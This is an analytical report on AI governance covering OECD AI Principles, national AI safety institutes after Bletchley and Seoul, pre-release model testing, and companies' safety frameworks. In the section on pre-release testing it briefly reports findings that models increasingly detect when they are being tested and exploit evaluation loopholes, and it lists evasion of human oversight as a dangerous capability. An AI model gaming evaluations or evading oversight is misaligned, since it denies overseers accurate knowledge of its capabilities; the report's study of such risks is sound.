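Formal adherence has spread much less than the principles' language. By July 2021, 46 governments had adhered, according to *AI Watch*, a guide to AI rules by the law firm White & Case. Only Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had joined the original 42. The total was the same in December 2023, although the number of jurisdictions in the database had kept growing. Governments seem to find it useful to appear in the database whether or not they have adhered to the principles.

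### What the adherents told the OECD

Some governments cite the Principles in their own documents, which is a better sign of influence than the counts. Of the 46 adherents, the OECD names about a dozen that refer to the Principles or draw on OECD work based on them. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye reported using them in their national strategies. Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for public bodies, and Mexico used them in recommendations on personal data. Britain and Israel based their principles for regulators on them. In the United States, the standards agency NIST drew on the Principles and the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems when it wrote its voluntary guide to managing AI risk.

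Officials mention the Principles in these documents, which is one of the tests for crediting a declaration, and most of the documents date from after 2019. The citations mainly show that the Principles influenced what governments wrote. Most of the documents are non-binding strategies or guidance, and each government might have written a similar one citing a different source. South Korea may be a stronger case because it used the Principles in its strategy, its ethical standards and its plan for putting trustworthy AI into practice.

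Most adherents that answered the 2023 questionnaire said adhering had helped them, and a few were neutral. Respondents valued the Principles as a starting point for national policy and as a common reference for dealing with other countries. Their main complaint was that such broad principles were hard to turn into practical measures. Some also lacked technical knowledge or money.

It is unclear how many governments held these views, because the OECD does not give the number of replies to the questions on implementation. It does report that 17 respondents answered a question on the opportunities of generative AI and only seven answered one on its risks. Seven replies would be 15% of the adherents, yet the OECD reports that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks. Governments that like the Principles were probably also more likely to reply.

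The complaint about vagueness is still credible, because governments had little reason to criticise a text they had helped to write. They asked for detailed guidance, technical standards, training, and ways to monitor and benchmark progress. In 2026 the OECD released an AI Policy Toolkit, which helps officials set priorities and search for examples of what other countries have done. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes it as deliberately non-prescriptive. The toolkit may make the Principles easier to apply, but it does not make them more precise or state the minimum an adherent has to do.

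### How a definition spread

The best-documented effect of the Recommendation comes from its definition of "AI system", although the definition does not call for any government action. A law on AI needs such a definition to establish which products it covers. If the definition is too narrow, developers can escape the law by changing their technique, and if it is too broad, the law covers ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

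The 2019 definition described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have defined. That fitted a program for scoring loan applications better than it fitted a chatbot. In November 2023 the OECD Council approved a new version, which the OECD still uses. Under this version, an AI system:

- is machine-based;
- has objectives, which may be "explicit or implicit", so nobody needs to have written them down;
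- *infers* from the input it receives how to produce its output, which helps to separate it from software that only follows rules its programmers wrote;
- produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or *content*, a word that the Council added to cover generative AI;
- can influence a physical or virtual environment.

Under the definition, systems also differ in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after deployment. It does not mention any particular technique, so it should not become outdated when developers adopt a new one.

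| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD ministers adopt the first definition |
| January 2021 | The US National AI Initiative Act becomes law, with a definition almost identical to the OECD's |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act, with a definition that refers to a list of techniques |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament votes for a definition much closer to the OECD's |
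| 8 November 2023 | The OECD Council adopts the revised definition |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, using the revised OECD definition with small changes |
| March 2024 | A Council of Europe committee finalises a convention on AI, using the same definition |

The shared wording is much stronger evidence of OECD influence than a count of strategies. Two governments can easily decide independently to fund AI research, but they are very unlikely to write the same long, unusual sentence. The EU's final text came a month after the OECD's revision, which fits with the EU having adopted the OECD's wording. The Commission's original proposal took a different approach, which is some evidence that the EU would otherwise have chosen a different definition. The AI Act's preamble also states that the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations.

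However, the Parliament's version of June 2023 already contained the phrases "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" five months before the OECD adopted them, so the OECD did not simply hand the EU a finished text. The OECD says that it replaced "real" with "physical" partly to align with "other international processes", and that it saw a "window of opportunity" to update the definition in 2023. This window was probably the final stage of the AI Act negotiations. Many of the same governments were involved in both the negotiations and the OECD's update, and they seem to have used the OECD to agree on wording they could all accept.

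The Council of Europe's use of the definition follows the same pattern. Its convention also took over the OECD's proposed description of an AI system's lifecycle, from design to retirement, two months before ministers approved it. The United States adopted the 2019 definition while it was still new. Without the OECD, these laws would still have defined AI, but their definitions would probably have differed more, making it harder for a company working in several countries to tell which of its products each law covered.

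### Why accountability spread less

Accountability is a much more demanding principle. Under it, the organisations and people who build or operate AI systems should answer for how well those systems work. The 2024 revision added that they should keep records of data and decisions, so that someone can work out what went wrong, and manage risk throughout a system's life.

The OECD's examples of progress on accountability are mostly guidance. France, Norway, Portugal and the United Kingdom had issued advice on AI in the public sector, South Korea had written a self-assessment checklist, and Singapore had launched a testing framework for companies. Canada had proposed a law that would have required developers to document their systems, but it never passed. The EU AI Act, which imposes binding duties, was not yet in force.

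Two countries went further after 2019. Spain set up an agency to supervise AI, and the Dutch data protection authority created a unit to oversee algorithms. But Spain was also preparing for the AI Act at the time and had begun testing its rules with the European Commission, so the Act is more likely than the Principles to have prompted the Spanish agency.

One of the toughest measures the OECD lists, under a different principle, is a Canadian directive that requires federal institutions to publish an assessment of an automated decision system before using it. The directive took effect in April 2019, a month before the Principles were adopted, so Canada had already accepted this kind of accountability for its own administration.

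None of the OECD's examples shows a company or public body facing consequences for a faulty AI system. Such cases may well have happened under ordinary consumer or data protection law, but the OECD's survey covers policies, not how governments apply them.

The difference in cost probably explains most of the gap. Adopting the common definition saves a government drafting time and makes its rules easier for foreign companies to follow, and the benefit grows as more governments adopt it. Accountability requires inspectors, budgets and a willingness to impose costs on domestic companies while competitors elsewhere may escape them. Downs and colleagues would expect a declaration without penalties to work better for the definition, because governments mainly need to coordinate on it and gain little by departing from it. The definition is also precise enough for legislators to copy directly, whereas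 the accountability principle leaves open who should answer to whom and what should happen if they don't.

### Ratings of individual countries

Several organisations now score countries separately, which the Council report did not do. The OECD (2026) published its own index, the OECD.AI Index, in February 2026 to measure national AI capabilities and track implementation of the Recommendation. It combines 28 indicators for OECD members into a composite score. The first results, for 2023 and 2024, showed large differences between countries and between parts of the index, according to NRAT (2026), Ukraine's national repository of academic texts.

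The index partly meets the adherents' request for benchmarks, but it has serious limits as a test of the Principles. It covers the five policy areas in the recommendations to governments but not the five values-based principles, which include accountability (OECD 2026, foreword). It also measures capability along with implementation, so a country with many AI researchers and data centres may score well because it is rich, whatever its government did after 2019. The index is not independent either, since the OECD wanted it to have a "government-endorsed methodology" (OECD, *AI Index* page). Government backing may make countries more willing to accept an unflattering score, but it also gives them a say in what the index measures.

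The best-known outside rating is *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, has published since 2021. The first edition rated 30 countries. Researchers review laws, official documents and government actions and score each country on 12 metrics, such as whether the public can take part in making AI policy, whether an independent agency oversees AI and whether people have a right to algorithmic transparency. The total score places the country in one of five tiers.

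The 2026 edition covers 90 countries. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026), by CAIDP's director, lists Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in the top tier. France and Germany are in the second, and China, India and Russia are in the fourth. CAIDP moved the United States down to the third tier because the Trump administration had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and withdrawn from international commitments. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that the American score might have been even lower without state laws.

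All six countries in the top tier adhere to the OECD Principles, and the three large countries in the fourth tier do not. The scoring method produces part of this pattern, which weakens it as evidence that the Principles shaped policy. Two of the 12 metrics are whether a country has endorsed the Principles and whether it has implemented them, so adherents start with an advantage. Most of the other metrics concern democracy and human rights, on which Norway would have outscored Russia long before the OECD adopted the Principles in 2019.

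CAIDP's index counts as an independent evaluation because CAIDP can publish it without any government's consent, but the group also campaigns for particular policies. It promoted the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and endorsing the convention is another of the index's metrics. Countries can score points for plans as well as results. Rotenberg's reasons for Canada's top ranking include the AI bill that parliament failed to pass.

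CAIDP's downgrade of the United States is more informative than the ranking as a whole. The United States adhered to the Principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, and CAIDP considers his second administration to have effectively abandoned those commitments. Adherence did not prevent this change, and the OECD has no procedure for responding to it. The Council does not suspend adherents, and a government that stops following the Principles can keep reporting new policies to the database.

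A third rating, the Global Index on Responsible AI, covers 135 countries in its second edition and gives more weight to what happens after a government adopts a policy. Its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, found that laws, strategies and international commitments were spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools needed to protect people's rights, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Many countries still relied mainly on non-binding principles and voluntary measures. The OECD's 2024 examples show the same imbalance among its adherents, most of which had a strategy long before they had anyone to supervise AI.

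## What did governments do after Bletchley and Seoul?

Governments acted on most of their promises from Bletchley and Seoul, although the wording was so loose that some had to do very little. At least nine of the signatory countries and the European Union have set up an AI safety institute or a similar body. Several of these bodies run joint tests, an international group of scientists has published two editions of a shared report on AI risks, and the British institute examines leading models before their release. The clearest failure is on thresholds for severe risk, which ministers in Seoul planned to work on. Two and a half years later, there is no sign that governments have agreed on any.

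### The institutes

The day after the Bletchley Declaration, some of its signatories made a more direct promise at a smaller session, which the UK government recorded in its chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries and the European Union planned to invest in public bodies that could test advanced models, "depending on their circumstances". Six months later, the same group signed the Seoul Declaration. The text on the Australian government's website supports "existing and ongoing efforts" to create institutes, so a government that already had one was complying from the start.

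Donelan (2023), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced Britain's AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley Declaration. The institute took over the staff and work of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team to test advanced models, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

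*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, gave it the job of testing advanced models, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. Under the paper, the institute is not a regulator, is not responsible for decisions to release models, and does not certify any system as safe.

The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, has grown quickly within those limits. By the spring of 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models and employed over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Its budget is about £66 million a year, and it reports more than £15 million in research grants.

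Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, and the Biden administration placed it in NIST, the US standards agency. Congress gave it $10 million for its first full year, a small fraction of the British budget. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. Australia did not announce its institute until November 2025, and promised it about A$30 million.

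| Government | Start | What the body grew out of |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | The Frontier AI Taskforce |
| United States | November 2023 | New unit in NIST |
| Japan | February 2024 | New unit in a government IT agency |
| European Union | Early 2024 | New AI Office in the European Commission |
| Singapore | May 2024 | New role for a university research centre founded in 2022 |
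| Canada | November 2024 | New body, with money from the April 2024 budget |
| South Korea | November 2024 | New unit in a state research institute |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Partnership of existing universities and research bodies |
| France | January 2025 | Joint structure for existing agencies, with no separate legal status |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | New unit in the industry department |

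*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits Britain with helping many of the later institutes and counts similar organisations in ten other countries. It links that figure to the British government's announcement of an international network in May 2024, before several of the bodies in the table existed. Any total depends on whether a partnership of existing agencies, as in France, counts as an institute.

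Most of these bodies also lack legal powers. The British institute cannot make a company hand over a model, and the American one began with voluntary agreements. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, because the AI Act lets it demand information from developers and evaluate their models.

The first two institutes both changed their names and remits in 2025. In February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He removed bias and free speech from its remit, put more weight on cyberattacks, weapons and fraud, and added a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome.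 Both bodies continued to test models for dangerous capabilities, so their work changed less than the new names imply. Neither change broke a promise, because the Seoul signatories had not specified what an institute should study.

### A network for comparing tests

In Seoul, the leaders who hoped for an international network also listed ways governments might work together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring accidents, and building tests and datasets. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Declaration but took part only through the EU. Kenya joined although it had not signed the declaration and had no institute.

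The members have mainly worked on testing methods. In a pilot before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released. Small differences in method affected the scores, so one institute could not simply rely on another's results. A larger group then tested two public models, from Google and Mistral, in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. In mid-2025 the members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and help with cyberattacks.

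These exercises are more than most declarations in this comparison have produced, and no institute could have done them alone, but they are modest. The first two involved only models that anyone could already use, so they gave no government early warning about a new one. The leaders had also listed the monitoring of accidents, which has been much less visible.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They dropped the word "safety", as the American institute had, and the new name describes fairly well what they had been doing. In late 2026 the most practical link between the members may be Inspect, the British institute's free toolkit for running tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes use it, including the American one. Since anyone can download Inspect, the institutes might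 have adopted it without a network.

### The shared scientific report

Governments resolved at Bletchley to support a research network, and the nearest thing to it is the *International AI Safety Report*. The Declaration does not mention the report, which countries agreed on separately at the summit. Britain, as host, commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. He presented an interim version in Seoul in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026.

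A team of more than 30 writers summarises existing research, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers consider the comments but have full discretion over the text, so governments have no veto. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The British institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

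This arrangement has kept a wide group of countries together. The 2026 edition names panel members from China and every other original signatory of the Bletchley Declaration except the United States, which had taken part in the first edition. But a nomination requires only one expert's time and, since the panel gives only technical feedback, does not commit the government to any conclusion.

It is harder to show that governments have used the report. The Seoul leaders said they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The report makes no policy recommendations, so there are none for a minister to adopt publicly. The British and Indian ministers who wrote forewords to the 2026 edition praised it as a basis for decisions, but neither named a decision he had based on it. Their support shows that governments value the project. Evidence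 that it influenced a particular law or budget would have to come from the documents behind that decision, and clear examples are scarce.

The report is still one of the better pieces of evidence that the Bletchley *summit* had an effect. It was new, work on it began after the summit, and its writers trace their mandate to the meeting. Other scientists would have published surveys of AI risk anyway, but probably not with nominees from China, the EU and Kenya commenting on the same draft. The side agreement and Britain's willingness to pay for a secretariat deserve more credit than anything in the Declaration.

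### Testing models before release

In the Bletchley chair's statement on testing, leaders and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, recognised the importance of working together on tests, which "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". No company promised to hand over a model, and nobody set a date or a minimum period for testing, although people often remember the companies agreeing at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release.

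The statement also divided the work by country, with each government accepting a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries". American companies develop most of the leading Western models, so that role fell mainly to Washington. The British institute has had to rely on companies that answer to another government, except for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

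Accounts of the first months differ. The AI Safety Institute announced in an early 2024 progress report that it had begun testing models before deployment. That April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given it anything like early access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Both may be accurate, because the institute could have begun with one company's model without having access to the others'.

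Access improved in August 2024, when the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release and published the findings. According to DSIT, the British institute had access agreements with the major frontier developers by 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. DSIT does not say how many of the 30-odd models it counts were tested before release.

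In September 2026 the arrangement briefly broke down. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing Politico, report that the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

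The Bletchley wording makes it hard to argue that this was an American breach. The United States was testing models from its own companies, as governments had envisaged in the statement. They had planned to share results only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", and had promised nothing about sharing the models themselves, so the statement did not cover the access that Britain had come to depend on.

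British MPs reached a similar view of their own country's position. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) praised the institute but warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also leaves open what happens when the institute considers a model more dangerous than its developer does. The committee wants Parliament to give the government statutory powers to access models and to stop a release. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) had already noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of frontier AI and had not yet done so. The committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for it.

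One argument for keeping testing voluntary is that companies may share more, and sooner, than the law could require, and engineers may be less willing to talk to a testing body that can block their product. The institute has tested more than 30 models in under three years, which supports this to some extent. But the 17 days in 2026 are a serious counterexample, since the companies' goodwill did not help once their own government had asked them to wait.

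Ministers at Bletchley worried mostly about getting access to models. Three years later the institutes have access to more of them, but that access has also become less useful on its own, because the institutes are less certain what a good test result means. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, more often than before, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. In November 2026 the British institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

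### The missing thresholds

The Seoul ministers had already named two dangerous capabilities: help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight. They postponed deciding how much help with a weapon is too much, how to measure it, and which safeguards would make the risk acceptable.

Governments had set the Paris summit as their target date for risk thresholds. The summit's closing statement, which Britain and the United States declined to sign, contained none, and governments do not appear to have agreed on any since. In Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's policy. Meanwhile, the companies that signed the separate Seoul commitments were setting their own thresholds.

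Several things probably contributed. The ministers did not assign the task to any particular body. France, the next host, had other priorities and widened the agenda to subjects such as culture and the future of work (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, 2025). The science was also immature. In his foreword to the 2026 report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, pointed to a shortage of quantitative benchmarks for managing risk.

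Incentives may matter more than any of these. An institute gives a government expertise and prestige, and the government can ignore its findings. With a shared threshold, a government would agree in advance when to act against a company, possibly a national champion, while a rival country might let its companies carry on. This is the kind of deep promise that Downs and colleagues expect states to avoid or break when nobody can punish them. The ministers' wording was also loose enough for them to drop the project without clearly breaking a commitment.

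The idea has partly returned in another form. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the hearing, lists them as human control, transparency about risks, independent verification and AI for good. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. Independent verification would need a standard to check against, but he proposed no threshold.

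### Who did little, and what China did

New Zealand appears to have done less than Britain. It joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement in May 2024 and the Bletchley Declaration that October, almost a year late, according to a UK government note under the text. Since then it has nominated an expert to the panel for the scientific report, but it appears to have created no AI safety institute and is not a founding member of the network. New Zealand was capable of following up on a declaration, because it had staffed and financed a whole unit for the Christchurch Call. But it had founded the Call, as Britain founded the AI summits. Most other signatories did more than New Zealand and less than Britain, and many of the smaller ones are closer to New Zealand. New Zealand did not break a promise, because both texts left every government to decide what its circumstances allowed.

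China signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not take part in the next day's session on testing. MLex (2024) reported that Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join the resulting agreements. China has continued to take part in the scientific report, which was open to everyone. A Chinese nominee sits on the report's panel, and two researchers from Tsinghua University are among its senior advisers.

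At home, China had acted before Bletchley. Since August 2023 its rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public. Officials wrote those rules largely to control content, not to address the frontier risks in the Declaration, but the rules give the Chinese government a legal power over releases that the British government lacks. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Like the French body, it brings together existing organisations, and it stayed outside the international network. It is unclear how much testing the association does itself.

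### Did the summits create the institutes?

Velasco and colleagues list the national institutes, "including in the UK and US", among the summits' early achievements. They know the history well but have a stake in it. Their paper drew on a workshop with people who had organised the summits, and its authors include Bengio and Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI at the time of Bletchley.

The timing counts against the two examples they name. Britain announced its institute before anyone signed the Declaration and built it from an existing team. The American announcement came on the summit's opening day, too early to be a consequence of the text. It is more plausible that the summit itself prompted the institutes, because governments wanted something to announce there and a fixed date can force decisions that officials would otherwise put off. This reading is supported by the statement on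 testing, in which Britain presented its institute as "its contribution to this collaboration". If so, the two governments could have signed a quite different declaration and still set up their institutes.

The later bodies are more likely to have resulted from the declarations. Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia all created new ones after signing at Bletchley. Canada put money for its body in its budget a month before Seoul, which suggests that the second summit did not prompt it. Singapore and France mostly gave existing organisations a new role. Australia took longest, and campaigners there had used the Seoul signature to press the government for an institute, which is one way a non-binding promise can work without enforcement.

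Bletchley had too few non-signatories for a useful comparison with signatories, but the Seoul Declaration allows a rough one. At least eight of its ten countries have an institute, compared with a much smaller share of the 18 Bletchley countries that did not sign it. But the same ten had already taken part in the testing session of November 2023, so Britain had selected the keenest governments before Seoul. India and China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but still set up their own bodies. All these governments were reacting to the same technology. Ritchie and colleagues trace Britain's change of course to the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022.

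That common cause can explain why so many governments wanted more expertise on AI, but it explains less well why they chose such similar bodies, often with the same name, within about two years of one another. They could have expanded a regulator or paid universities to do the work. The OECD's definition of an AI system spread in much the same way, by giving governments a ready model to copy. Without the summits, several of these countries would probably still have had a government team testing AI models by 2026, but some would have started later, and the teams would have had more trouble working together.

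## Did AI companies keep the commitments they made in Seoul?

Most of the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments published a safety framework, although some were late and several never did. It is much harder to tell whether they have kept the more important promise, to hold back a model whose risks they cannot control, because most frameworks are too vague for an outsider to know when it would apply. Four leading developers have also weakened their own versions of that promise. OpenAI did withhold a new model over safety concerns in September 2026, but its framework probably did not require it to.

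### What the companies owed

Outsiders can at least try to check four of the commitments companies made in Seoul: to publish a framework before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to say what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and to hold back a model whose risks stay above the thresholds.

The wording gives companies some room to avoid the commitments. The commitments cover only frontier models, so a company that had fallen behind could argue that it had no models that required a framework. The companies' right to change their approach also applies to all eight numbered paragraphs. In AGORA's copy of the text, the fourth paragraph includes the promise not to deploy a dangerous model, so a company could argue that it may revise even that promise.

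### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. It concluded that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. In the group's tracker, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project judged what the companies' frameworks said as well as whether they were published. Meta, for instance, had released a framework a week before the summit but was still among the ten.

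Four more companies joined after Seoul: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two joined later.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing AI rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document explains how the company manages severe risks from frontier models, which both companies had promised to do.

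The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers fewer companies. It graded nine developers, seven of which had signed in Seoul, on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all had a framework in force. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had none, almost 16 months after the deadline. There is no sign that 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute has published one either, or that IBM or Samsung has replaced its partial document. The Index did not cover the other seven companies with frameworks (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA), so less is known about what they have done in 2026.

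Mistral has responded to its failing grade in the Index, but not specifically to the missing framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's complaint that the Index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. Mistral also objected to a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. These objections concern who should control AI and don't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised. Meta and NVIDIA have also released open-weight models, and both wrote frameworks. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies supply a framework to the European Commission's AI Office, so it may have an unpublished one.

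The Seoul deadline seems to have had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before they signed, so those frameworks did not result from the commitments. The other nine frameworks came later, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in the days before the Paris summit. Without a shared deadline, so many competitors probably would not have published the same kind of document at the same time.

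Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. The American firms include most of the leading developers, which had more reason to write a framework and more staff to do it. The three from elsewhere, Cohere, G42 and Naver, are better evidence that signing mattered, because none of them leads the field and each could have argued that the commitments did not apply to it.

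### What the frameworks contain

METR recorded which common elements each of the twelve frameworks contained in December 2025. Three of these elements closely match what the companies promised in Seoul.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
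| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Ten months after the deadline, only six of the twenty signatories had written frameworks containing all three elements at the core of the Seoul promise. Cohere's framework is the furthest from that promise because it deals mainly with problems such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, not with catastrophic risks.

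An element marked "yes" in the table is present but may be weak. METR credits xAI with thresholds and with conditions for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about deployment, and concluded that the thresholds were effectively non-binding. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, xAI says it "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures described there.

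### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI produced the most detailed assessment of the frameworks' quality. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, giving supporting quotations and a suggestion for improvement with each score. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible.

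Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 60% and 10% on two equally important criteria and another scored 20% and 50%, each would average 35%. A company that adopted the better practice on both would average 55%. For the twelve frameworks, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median score.

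| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies also have the least excuse, because appointing an executive in charge of risk or having internal auditors check the work doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail something close to a risk officer. Even the best scores for risk analysis were low, but that is easier to excuse because the methods for measuring these risks are still immature.

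The scores compare what companies had written down with criteria much more demanding than the Seoul text, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, by way of an earlier proposal that Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, had helped to write. A careful company whose document lacked detail would score badly, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The peer ceiling is more useful for judging the companies because it includes only practices that at least one of them had already adopted.

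All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. The Seoul commitments require thresholds that can be checked, so even among the companies that published a framework, most have probably fallen short.

### Why it is hard to show that a company broke its word

The version of Anthropic's policy in force at the end of 2025 had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Suppose Anthropic tests this with a harmless laboratory task, and students with access to the model complete 40% of the steps while students without it complete 30%. Someone could call that difference significant and say the model has crossed the threshold. The company could reply that ten percentage points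 on a practice task is a minor improvement, and no one could prove it wrong from the threshold's wording.

The same problem arises after a company accepts that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal advisory group recommends what is sufficient, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. In the framework it released before the Paris summit, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". This wording lets Meta decide how much protection it can afford.

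Outsiders also lack much of the evidence they need to judge compliance, because the Seoul text lets companies withhold sensitive details. Even the information that a framework is in operation may come from the company itself. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", but it based at least Anthropic's entry on the company's answer to a survey.

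Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework by saying they offer flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. This is a fair argument about measurement, since a precise but wrong number could be worse than a loose description, but it doesn't justify vagueness about who makes the decision or what happens next. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as important as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

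### Google's late model card

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over whether the company had kept its Seoul commitments. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental. About three weeks later it published a model card, which describes a model's capabilities and safety tests, but critics said the card lacked detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

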